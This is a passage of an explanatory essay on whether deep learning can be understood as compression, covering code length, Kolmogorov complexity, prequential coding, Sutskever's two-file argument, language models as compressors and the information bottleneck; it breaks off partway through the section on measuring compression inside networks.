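# Can neural networks be understood through compression alone?

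## Compression, levels of analysis and what it means to understand a network

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with many layers. It is used in chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. An automatic procedure changes these numbers slightly after each batch of examples until the function's outputs fit the data. The trained network can perform very well, but the people who trained it usually cannot say what steps it takes to get from a question to an answer.

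Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, offers one way to understand neural networks. Anyone with a good predictor of some data can turn it into a good compressor, and vice versa, so training a network to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. Some researchers conclude that compression is most of what there is to understand about deep learning. Others reply that this leaves out how a network represents things and what it computes with those representations. They disagree partly about the evidence from real networks and partly about what should count as understanding one.

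### Weights, activations and loss

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed, simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights make up most of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) and stay fixed once training ends. The units' outputs, called activations, change with every input. For a layer of 1,000 units, one input yields a list of 1,000 activations, which researchers treat as a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space corresponds to a particular combination of changes in the units' activations.

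Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nobody specifies the intermediate steps of the network's computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, which is why researchers typically do not know how their own models perform a task.

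A language model is a network that predicts text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its main training task as next-token prediction, which means predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The loss at that step depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

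Researchers who look inside networks also often describe them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses, such as a passage being in French. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ku and colleagues list the induction head as one example. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

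### Code length

Suppose a text uses only four symbols, and a predictor gives them these probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The message ABC becomes 010110, which is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A reader can split it up again without commas because no codeword is the beginning of another. Over a long text in which the symbols occur at these rates, the code averages 1.75 bits per symbol, against 2 bits for a code that treats all four alike. A predictor saves space only if it fits the data. If D were by far the most common symbol, the same code would do worse than the 2-bit code, since every D takes 3 bits.

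The rule behind the table is that an item costs −log2 *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents this as his most important observation: every probability distribution has a matching code and every such code a matching distribution, with short codewords for probable items. The code length of a whole body of data is the sum of these costs, that is, the number of bits it takes to store the data with that predictor. For a text of *n* tokens,

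code length = −log2 *p*(x₁) − log2 *p*(x₂ given x₁) − … − log2 *p*(xₙ given everything before it).

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) applies the same calculation to current language models. Encoding "Paris" takes 0.15 bits if its probability was 0.9, and 6.64 bits if it was 0.01.

A coder cannot write 0.15 of a binary digit, so in practice it has to encode many tokens together, as arithmetic coding does. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the word AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their probabilities. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval in the same way, and the letter I narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36. By the end of the message, the width of the interval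 equals the product of all the probabilities, and the coder writes down a short binary number that identifies the interval. Apart from rounding, the length of this number is within about two bits of the ideal code length for the entire message. To decode it, the receiver must run the same model, rebuild the same intervals and read off the symbols.

All of this is lossless compression, meaning the receiver recovers the data exactly. Lossy compression permanently discards part of the data. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the familiar examples of MP3 files, which drop frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEG images, which drop colour variations that people hardly see. You can judge a lossless compressor by file size alone, but to judge a lossy one you also need to decide which errors matter and to whom.

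### Shortest programs and two-part codes

A code length depends on the predictor. We can try to remove that dependence by looking for the shortest description of any kind. The most general kind of description is a computer program, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a short loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third, which has about four times as many 0s as 1s, lies in between. It has no simple pattern, but a code designed for the imbalance can store it in roughly 7,200 bits. A compressor can exploit any regularity, exact or statistical, and this is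 the intuition behind treating learning as compression.

Kolmogorov complexity is hard to use in practice. It can't be computed in general, because no computer program can find the shortest program for every piece of data. It also depends on the programming language. The shortest lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, which is negligible for a huge file but may determine the result for a small one.

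Statisticians therefore use more modest descriptions, and the simplest is the two-part code. The first part states a model of the data, and the second corrects what the model gets wrong and fills in what it leaves open. The description length is the total length of the two parts. Grünwald's example from physics is a table of heights and falling times. You write down the coefficients of Newton's law and the small deviations of the measurements from it, instead of listing every time to full precision. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point would need no corrections, but stating the curve would take more bits than it saved, so the best model is usually fairly simple and slightly wrong. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) develops the related idea that data divide into a structural part and a random part, and that the structural part holds the meaning.

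For a language model, the first part of the code is enormous. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The output was 8.3% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. But the receiver also needs the model, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Including them brings the total to 14,008% of the original size.

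That number is less damning than it sounds, because a single gigabyte is a tiny test for such a model. Over terabytes of text, the size of the parameters would matter far less relative to the data. Another method counts the training script instead of the parameters, but it requires both sender and receiver to train the model themselves. The comparison does show that we can't say how well a network compresses without specifying the data and which bits we count. Grünwald notes more generally that, in two-part codes, the same model can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the choice of code for the model needs its own justification.

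### Marr's three levels

Bits measure how much, and they are silent on by what steps. The usual vocabulary for that difference comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that a machine which processes information needs explaining at three levels of analysis. For a chess program they look like this:

- At the computational level, the program takes a position and picks a move that helps to win the game. An account at this level covers the goal, the rules, and why one move is better than another.
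- At the level of representation and algorithm, the program might store the board as a list of 64 squares, look three moves ahead, score each resulting position by counting pieces, and pick the move with the best score.
- At the level of implementation, there is compiled code running on a particular processor with a particular memory.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Another program with the same goal could look up stored positions and do hardly any search, and the same search could run on quite different hardware. To beat the three-move program, it helps to know that it looks only three moves ahead, because you can then set a trap that closes on the fourth. That fact isn't in the rules of chess or the processor's manual. The compiled code contains it in a sense, but someone has to work it out.

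Two systems can hold the same information but differ in what they can easily do with it if they represent it differently. Marr uses the example of the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard.

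Marr also pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways under strain, so researchers can tell them apart from the outside. He applied this to his own work with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain combines the images from two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the algorithm they had first proposed, so they proposed another, without changing their account of what the brain has to compute.

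Both sides of the argument about compression can find support in Marr. He gave special weight to the computational level and criticized research that described neurons without asking what they were for. But he also held that understanding an information-processing device completely requires an account at all three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same requirement to artificial networks.

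For neural networks, the middle level of Marr's scheme, which covers algorithms and representations, is the difficult one. Ku and colleagues observe that people understand the training objective well because they wrote it, whereas training produces the algorithms and representations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) considers it a trivial use of Marr's scheme to call the activations the representation and the network's arithmetic the algorithm, because these labels don't explain what the activations stand for or what procedure the arithmetic carries out.

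### A table of sums

Addition modulo 113 is a small example that raises most of the question. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Someone who sees no pattern in it can do no better than to give the 113 possible values equal probability, and so needs log2 113, or about 6.82, bits to encode each entry. The whole table then takes about 87,000 bits, or 10.9 kilobytes.

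A single line in the programming language Python reproduces it exactly:

`[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

That is 51 characters, about a two-hundredth of the size of the table. The % sign tells the computer to divide by 113 and keep the remainder. Here is another line that produces the same table:

`[a+b-113*(a+b>112) for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

This one has 59 characters and uses no division. It subtracts 113 when the sum is too large, and one subtraction is always enough because the largest possible sum is 224.

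Measures of compression distinguish both programs from a stored copy of the table, which gives the same answers but is two hundred times as long. They therefore capture the difference between having the rule and having memorised the cases. But they hardly distinguish the two programs from each other. Each predicts every entry with certainty, so the code length of the table is zero under both and neither needs corrections. The subtracting program is eight characters longer because Python has a symbol for remainders. In a language without one, it could easily be the shorter program.

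The difference between the programs matters only outside the table, where they can give different answers. For 200 + 200, the dividing program gives 61, which is correct, and the subtracting program gives 287. A defender of compression can fairly answer that a larger table would have exposed this error, since the subtracting program would then need corrections that made its description longer. But someone who has only the original table and wants to know what will happen beyond it has to look at the programs' steps.

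Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, but there has been confusion over whether these networks share a solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of this confusion to comparisons that mix up levels of abstraction.

### Three readings of "deep learning is compression"

People who say that deep learning is compression may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

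They may mean that training minimises code length, which is a mathematical result. The usual loss for a language model is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that occurred. This is the code length per token, up to the choice of units, so lowering the loss shortens the code. Delétang and colleagues accordingly describe maximum compression as the objective of current language model training. The result has undisputed limits. It covers training by prediction, but not later stages that reward a chatbot for preferred answers, which have a different objective. It also leaves out the bits needed to encode the parameters, which a strict count would include, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges.

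They may mean that the trained network is itself a compressed form of its data. This is a description of the network, and it differs from the result about code length, where the network is a tool for losslessly compressing some file through arithmetic coding. Here the weights are the compressed form of the training text, and nobody expects to recover that text in full. Conklin and colleagues similarly argue that large language models are best seen as lossy compression, because training retains only the information relevant to the objective, and they explicitly distinguish this view from the work on lossless coding. They also grant that researchers disagree about how to assess compression. How apt the description is therefore depends on what one measures and where.

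Or they may mean that once you know what a network compresses, and how well, you know enough to understand it. This claim is disputed, but it has some support, because knowing only the objective can lead to surprising predictions. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others in 2024, who reasoned, without looking inside the network, that a system trained on text prediction should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" far more often. With a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Conklin and colleagues add that it makes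 sense to study the whole model because large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related argument that we already know how networks work, because we know their structure, their role and the function we ask them to approximate.

Two programs compress the table of sums almost equally well by different steps, and a person who knows only the data and the code length cannot tell which one is running. How serious this problem is for real networks depends on whether training on given data nearly always leads to the same algorithm. If it does, the data and the degree of compression would nearly determine the algorithm, and an account based on compression would miss little. If networks with equal code lengths often work differently inside, the account misses something, and how much that matters depends on whether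 the difference ever affects their behavior. Defining "how it compresses" to include every step of the procedure would save the claim, but an account of compression would then already contain the algorithm, and the two sides would no longer disagree.

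## How learning came to be described as compression, 1948 to 2026

### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, founded information theory in 1948 with a paper on how short a message can become without losing anything. The limit depends on how predictable the message is, and in 1951 he estimated it for English by asking people to guess. A volunteer who had seen the text so far guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the following one. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. A code that treats the 26 letters and the space alike needs about 4.75 bits.

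The guesses can also serve as a code. If you write down only how many guesses each letter took, most of the text turns into 1s, which are easy to compress. To get the text back, Shannon imagined giving the numbers to the volunteer's identical twin, who would make the same guesses and so know which letter each number meant. Language models compress text in the same way, with a second copy of the network decoding it.

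Shannon's volunteers relied on a lifetime of experience with English, but in 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict without such knowledge, by averaging the forecasts of every possible program. As Delétang and colleagues present the method, a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. This turns Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations, into a formula with a guarantee. If one of the programs is 1,000 bits long and would encode a certain file in 50,000 bits, the weighted average encodes the same file in at most 51,000 bits, even though nobody picked that program in advance. Researchers call the excess, here at most 1,000 bits, the regret. No computer can calculate the average, since it covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

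Jorma Rissanen, an engineer at IBM who had helped to invent arithmetic coding, gave statisticians a version they could use. His 1978 minimum description length principle replaces the set of all programs with a limited family of models and picks the one with the shortest description length. For simple families, as a rule of thumb, describing the model takes about ½ log2 *n* bits per parameter, where *n* is the number of data points, because the data do not determine each parameter more precisely than that.

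The rule implies that a large neural network could never compress its training labels. With 60,000 examples, the rule assigns about 8 bits to each parameter, so a network with a million parameters takes about 8 million bits to describe. Encoding 60,000 labels from ten classes with no model at all takes only 199,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that the rule rests on assumptions that deep networks usually violate, but how to count the bits in a network properly was still an open question.

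### Weights that are cheap to describe

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed one way in 1993. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, they observed that a weight needs little precision if nearby values work just as well. They added random noise to the weights during training and minimised the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and the errors. This training keeps a weight precise only when the precision saves more bits on the errors than it adds to the weights.

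Their method of counting is known as bits-back coding. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on 1,024 possible values for a weight, so that naming one takes 10 bits. If 256 of those values would work equally well, the sender can use 8 bits of an unrelated message to choose among them. The receiver uses the weights to recover the training data, repeats the training to find which 256 values were acceptable, and reads those 8 bits from the sender's choice. Only the other 2 bits count toward describing the weight.

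This idea grew into a family of techniques called variational methods. Blier and Ollivier tested it, along with several rivals, on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). In their setting, Alice and Bob both have the images, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Bob doesn't have her trained network either, so the total must include the bits for whatever he needs to know about it.

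| How Alice sends the labels | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model, ten classes equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights of a network shrunk for storage | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending the weights directly fails to compress the labels, even after engineers have shrunk the network as far as they can. The variational code does compress them, but it favoured small networks that classified poorly, with under 70% accuracy on CIFAR10 against 93% for the best prequential network. Blier and Ollivier were surprised that variational training, which explicitly minimises description length, gave longer descriptions than prequential coding, which never sends the weights.

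### Charging for each label before learning it

The winning method, prequential coding, is short for "predictive sequential" and dates to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both train on those labels with the same procedure and the same random numbers, so their networks stay identical. Alice then uses her network's predictions to encode the next batch, both train again, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network without Alice sending any weights.

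An invented case shows the arithmetic. There are 4,000 labels, each one of four kinds, so a label costs 2 bits without a model. Alice sends them in four batches of 1,000:

- The first batch costs 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits.
- After some training, the second costs 1.2 bits per label, or 1,200 bits.
- The third costs 0.6 bits per label, or 600 bits.
- The last costs 0.4 bits per label, or 400 bits.

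The total is 4,200 bits instead of 8,000. The sum doesn't include the number of weights, so a huge network incurs no penalty for its size as long as it learns quickly.

A large network can memorise random labels and reach 100% accuracy on its training examples, so training accuracy is a poor sign of learning. Prequential coding encodes each label using the network's predictions before it has trained on that label, so memorising the label afterwards doesn't shorten the code. Blier and Ollivier prove that, with high probability, no code can save more than a few bits on random labels. A network can compress labels this way only if it has learned something that holds for examples it hasn't yet seen.

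The method has its own weaknesses. A big network can do worse than guessing while it has few examples, and these early losses stay in the total. One of the CIFAR10 networks was beating the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Blier and Ollivier reduced the problem by letting Alice switch between models. The code length also depends on the training procedure. On CIFAR10, they shortened it considerably by training the same type of network with altered copies of the images and a technique that stabilises the activations. The code length therefore measures how efficiently a whole learning procedure works on some data, and two procedures that reach the same final weights by different routes could get different totals.

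One might estimate the description length of the final network alone by subtraction. In the invented case, suppose the finished network could encode all 4,000 labels in 1,200 bits. The full transmission took 4,200 bits and left Bob with both the labels and the network, so one might assign the remaining 3,000 bits to the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area under the training loss curve and above the level where the loss settles. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a network has absorbed, and calls it convenient for anyone who already has a loss curve, but not rigorous.

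Blier and Ollivier had offered the subtraction as an interpretation, without a proof. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), published this October, supplies one by showing that the prequential regret, again the excess over what a better predictor would have needed, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length is measured relative to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce from the given inputs, so weights take few bits to describe if the procedure was likely to produce them anyway. This is a sensible way to count, but the bits depend on both the weights and the training procedure, so a reader can't convert them into a list of what the network has learned.

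### Sutskever's two files

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known recent version of the case for compression in August 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley called "An Observation on Generalization". He began by asking why unsupervised learning, which uses raw data without labels, works. Learning from labelled examples comes with a mathematical guarantee that if a model does well on its training examples, and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples, it will do well on new examples from the same source. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee. Developers train a language model to predict the next word because they want it to translate or answer questions, but there was no mathematical guarantee that learning to predict would help with those tasks.

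He explained it with two files, X and Y, where X is a large body of raw data and Y is the data for the task. For example, X might be a library of English and French books that compresses to 200 megabytes, and Y a list of English sentences with French translations that compresses to 3 megabytes. Compressed separately, they take 203 megabytes. If the files are joined end to end before compression, a good compressor can use the vocabulary and grammar in the books to shorten the list of translations, so the joint file might take only 201 megabytes. The 2 megabytes saved measure the structure the files share, and someone who already has X needs only 1 more megabyte to get Y.

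The space saved depends on the compressor as well as on the files. Gzip looks back at most 32 kilobytes, so it would miss almost everything the library and the list have in common, and its output would be about 203 megabytes. If Y were a file of random digits, even the best compressor would save nothing. Sutskever therefore wanted a method with low regret, meaning that no other method could have got much more help from X. Even with such a method, the raw data may turn out not to be useful.

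In theory, Kolmogorov complexity provides this method. Suppose a rival's 50-kilobyte decompressor rebuilds both files from 201 megabytes of compressed data. The decompressor and its data together make a program that outputs both files, so the shortest such program is at most 201.05 megabytes long, plus a small constant. The same reasoning applies to any rival, because the ideal compressor can always include the rival's program.

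The theoretical goal is then the shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X for free, written K(Y | X). A network can't easily take an entire library as its input, so Sutskever used a theorem that connects this goal with joint compression:

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X), up to a small logarithmic term.

In the example, 201 = 200 + 1. Compressing X and Y together already makes the best use of X for compressing Y. In a December 2025 note in *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that explains the talk, the author calls the detour through K(Y | X) unnecessary, since the observer has both files and can look for the shortest program for the pair from the start.

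The last step replaces the ideal compressor with a neural network. A network with many layers can carry out small programs, and gradient descent searches its possible weights for ones that lower the loss. The loss on the combined data is a sum of code lengths, so training on both files is a form of joint compression if we leave out the bits needed to describe the weights. A larger network can imitate more programs, and Sutskever suggested that this may be why larger networks work better.

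Every step of the argument except the last holds for the shortest program, and the last step is an analogy. To support it, Sutskever pointed to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict images pixel by pixel. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of one of the network's layers to recognise what the pictures showed. The better the network predicted pixels, the better the classifier did. The experiment confirms that predicting raw data can help with a different task in images, where this was less obvious than in text. It doesn't show that the network came close to the shortest program, which nobody can compute for comparison.

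Sutskever and his audience also discussed where the analogy fails. The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* highlights an audience comment that the order of the data doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity but does affect a network in training. Sutskever attributed this to gradient descent being a weak search procedure, according to *Ilya Sutskever*, a written summary of the talk. The ideal compressor considers all programs afresh, whereas gradient descent gradually changes the same weights, and what a network learns early tends to persist. He said that the analogy clearly does not apply everywhere. He also granted that next-word prediction in text can be explained without compression, which is why he turned to images.

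*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* adds that the theory ignores running time. The shortest program might take longer than the age of the universe to produce its output, but a network has to answer after a fixed number of steps. A realistic theory would have to identify which regularities a network can exploit within those steps, which depends on how the network computes.

Sutskever himself raised the limitation that matters most for understanding networks. Simple classifiers of the kind used with iGPT work only if the relevant information lies along directions in the activation space. Researchers repeatedly find that it does, but he said that the compression theory does not explain why. The theory predicts that useful information will be somewhere in the network, but not what form it will take.

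### A text model that compresses pictures

Some researchers had long treated compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this to Matt Mahoney, who proposed text compression as a benchmark in 1999, and Marcus Hutter, who launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006. Hutter and other researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *Language Modeling Is Compression* a month after Sutskever's talk.

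Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors, using arithmetic coding to turn the predicted probabilities into bits. They split each file into 2,048-byte pieces and kept the weights fixed, so the model carried no information from one piece to the next. They used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recordings of people reading aloud. They converted the image and audio bytes into tokens that the models could process.

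The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the model. The four standard programs, which include PNG for images and FLAC for sound, compressed whole files.

| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG | FLAC | Small network, 3.2 million parameters | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3 | 23.0 | 42.9 | 89.5 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| Images | 70.7 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 215.8 | 48.0 |
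| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 228.2 | 21.0 |
| Random bytes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107.8 | 224.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, beat the specialised programs on images and speech. (The paper's abstract gives it even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of any other kind of data. Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning, a large model's ability to adapt to patterns in its input without changing its weights. The compression rate improved as each piece went on, which fits this explanation. So Chinchilla contains some general procedure for finding patterns in unfamiliar data. The percentages measure how well that procedure works, but identifying it would require other evidence.

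Counting the parameters reverses the ranking on Wikipedia. The small network goes from 17.0% to 17.7% and takes first place, though it had an advantage because its training text made up a tenth of the test file. Chinchilla drops to last because its parameters take up far more space than the file. Without its parameters, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2, but the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of Wikipedia text to beat LZMA2 with them included. When Delétang and colleagues varied the size of small networks, they found that each amount of data had a best size, beyond which the extra parameters took up more space than they saved. Prequential coding would avoid counting the parameters, but the researchers judged that it would take far too much computation for models of Chinchilla's size.

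The equivalence also lets a compressor serve as a predictor. You can append each possible next symbol to a text, see how much the compressed file grows, and give higher probability to the symbols that add less. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete pictures whose right half they had removed. Its results were much noisier than Chinchilla's, though neither produced coherent pictures. Both systems predict and compress, but gzip records repeated strings while Chinchilla passes numbers through layers of weights, so calling them predictors or compressors doesn't explain how either one works.

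The form of the data affects how well a network compresses it, even when the information stays the same. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on identical text, split either into single characters or into longer tokens from a vocabulary of up to 20,000. Either version can be converted into the other without loss. A network with 200,000 parameters compressed the text to 19.3% of its original size with the largest vocabulary, compared with 22.9% with single characters. A network with 38 million parameters did better with single characters, reaching 6.4% rather than 9.0%. An ideal compressor wouldn't show this difference, because a shortest program could include the conversion and be only negligibly longer. Real networks show it because they handle some representations better than others.

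### Code length and benchmark scores

If compression is a measure of intelligence, models that compress better should also do better on other tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* checked this for 31 models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. Yuzhen Huang and three colleagues measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They chose recent text because the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would put every point exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. A model's average score typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points.

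The overall correlation is based on at most 19 of the 31 models, because the other 12 specialized in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own subject. The 19 belonged to nine series, and models in a series share much of their design and training data. All of them date from 2024 or earlier. The study covers only base models, because further training to follow instructions or hold conversations makes a model worse at compressing ordinary text.

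Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit because they found signs that the models had been trained on some of the test questions. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the case confirms that a developer can raise a model's scores without improving its compression. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't suit the test, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether findings from ordinary language carry over to code, because code has strict grammar and explicitly defined abstractions.

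Such a correlation can justify using bits per character as an easy way to estimate a base model's ability, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* lists evaluation and the choice of training data among the current uses of compression. The correlation can't show that compression causes the ability, since larger models trained on more data improve at both. If size explained everything, the choice of text would matter less, so the weaker correlations for mismatched text count against the simplest version of this objection. But bits per character and test scores both measure a model's outputs, so two models could match on both and still differ in how they arrive at their answers.

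### A blurry JPEG and a calculator

Six months before Sutskever's talk, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the comparison with compression to a wide audience and drew a much less flattering conclusion from it. His February 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", opens with a story about a photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company noticed that their copies of a floor plan gave three rooms the same area, although the areas in the original were different. The copier used lossy compression, and because the three labels were similar, it stored only one and printed it three times, which made the copies legible but wrong.

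Chiang suggested thinking of ChatGPT as a lossy copy of the text on the web. It keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and it fills the gaps with something plausible, as image software does when it enlarges a JPEG. On this view, a chatbot's fluent falsehoods are compression artefacts. ChatGPT seems to understand its sources because it rephrases them instead of quoting them, but it may do so only because it could not store the originals.

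Chiang also gave the best argument against his own picture. The best way to compress a text file of a million worked arithmetic examples would probably be to discover the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also get every future example right. Strong compression would then require something that looks very much like understanding. He didn't think the language models of the day had got that far. He noted that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was nearly always right when it added two-digit numbers but right only about a tenth of the time with five digits, although the web contains plenty of explanations of how to carry the one.

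Suppose we use the calculator to compress a million additions of random four-digit numbers. The questions take about 3.3 megabytes, and no program can shrink them, because the numbers are random. Someone who doesn't know how to add needs about 1.7 megabytes more for the answers. A calculator program of less than a hundred bytes can replace those stored answers. With only ten additions, the answers take about 17 bytes, so storing them takes less space than the program. Pressure to compress therefore favours the rule over the memorised cases once there are enough cases, which is a reason to expect a well-trained network to contain more than a blurry copy of its data. But any correct method of adding would save almost exactly as much, as the two short programs for addition modulo 113 did.

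Roughly 75 years of work on compression have established that training a network to predict also trains it to compress. A short code for unseen data requires real regularities, and Blier and Ollivier's experiments show that a large number of parameters is no obstacle. But this work explains little about the steps inside the trained network. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* notes that algorithmic information theory doesn't assume that a model has internal representations, whereas theories such as the information bottleneck concern what a representation keeps and discards. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects understanding with compression but concludes that compression alone doesn't determine what has been understood. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses prequential coding to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data, but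 cautions in a footnote that this refers to predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information".

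## Measuring compression inside networks, 2015 to 2026

Code lengths come from a network's predictions, so they don't measure what happens in the layers between input and output. Since 2015, researchers have tried to measure compression inside networks by estimating how much information about the input each layer's activations retain. The results are more directly relevant to how a network represents things, but they depend heavily on the measurement method.

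### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. For an input X and a network's representation of it, Z, the formula is

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average number of bits needed to encode the input. H(X|Z) is the average number still needed when Z is already known.

Suppose a network receives one of four equally likely words, "robin", "sparrow", "trout" or "salmon", and has to classify the animal as a bird or not. Identifying the word takes 2 bits, and the yes-or-no label Y takes 1 bit. A representation that keeps everything has 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. One that keeps only the label has 1 bit about each, so it predicts the label just as well with half the information about the input.

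Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this preference into a formula in 1999 and called it the information bottleneck. The best representation is the one with the lowest value of

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

Under this objective, a representation should keep as little information about the input as possible, but each bit it keeps about the label offsets β bits of storage. The table gives the result for four representations and two values of β.

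| What the representation keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Score if β = 2 | Score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Whether it is a bird | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Whether it starts with S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 2, the best choice is to keep only the label, which is whether the animal is a bird. With β at 0.5, it is best to keep nothing, because the label doesn't justify the storage it takes up. Keeping only whether the word starts with S compresses just as much as keeping the label, but it doesn't preserve whether the animal is a bird.

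### Fitting, then compressing

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the formula to deep networks. Each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one discards. They proposed plotting each layer as a point on an information plane, with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Y;Z) on the other.

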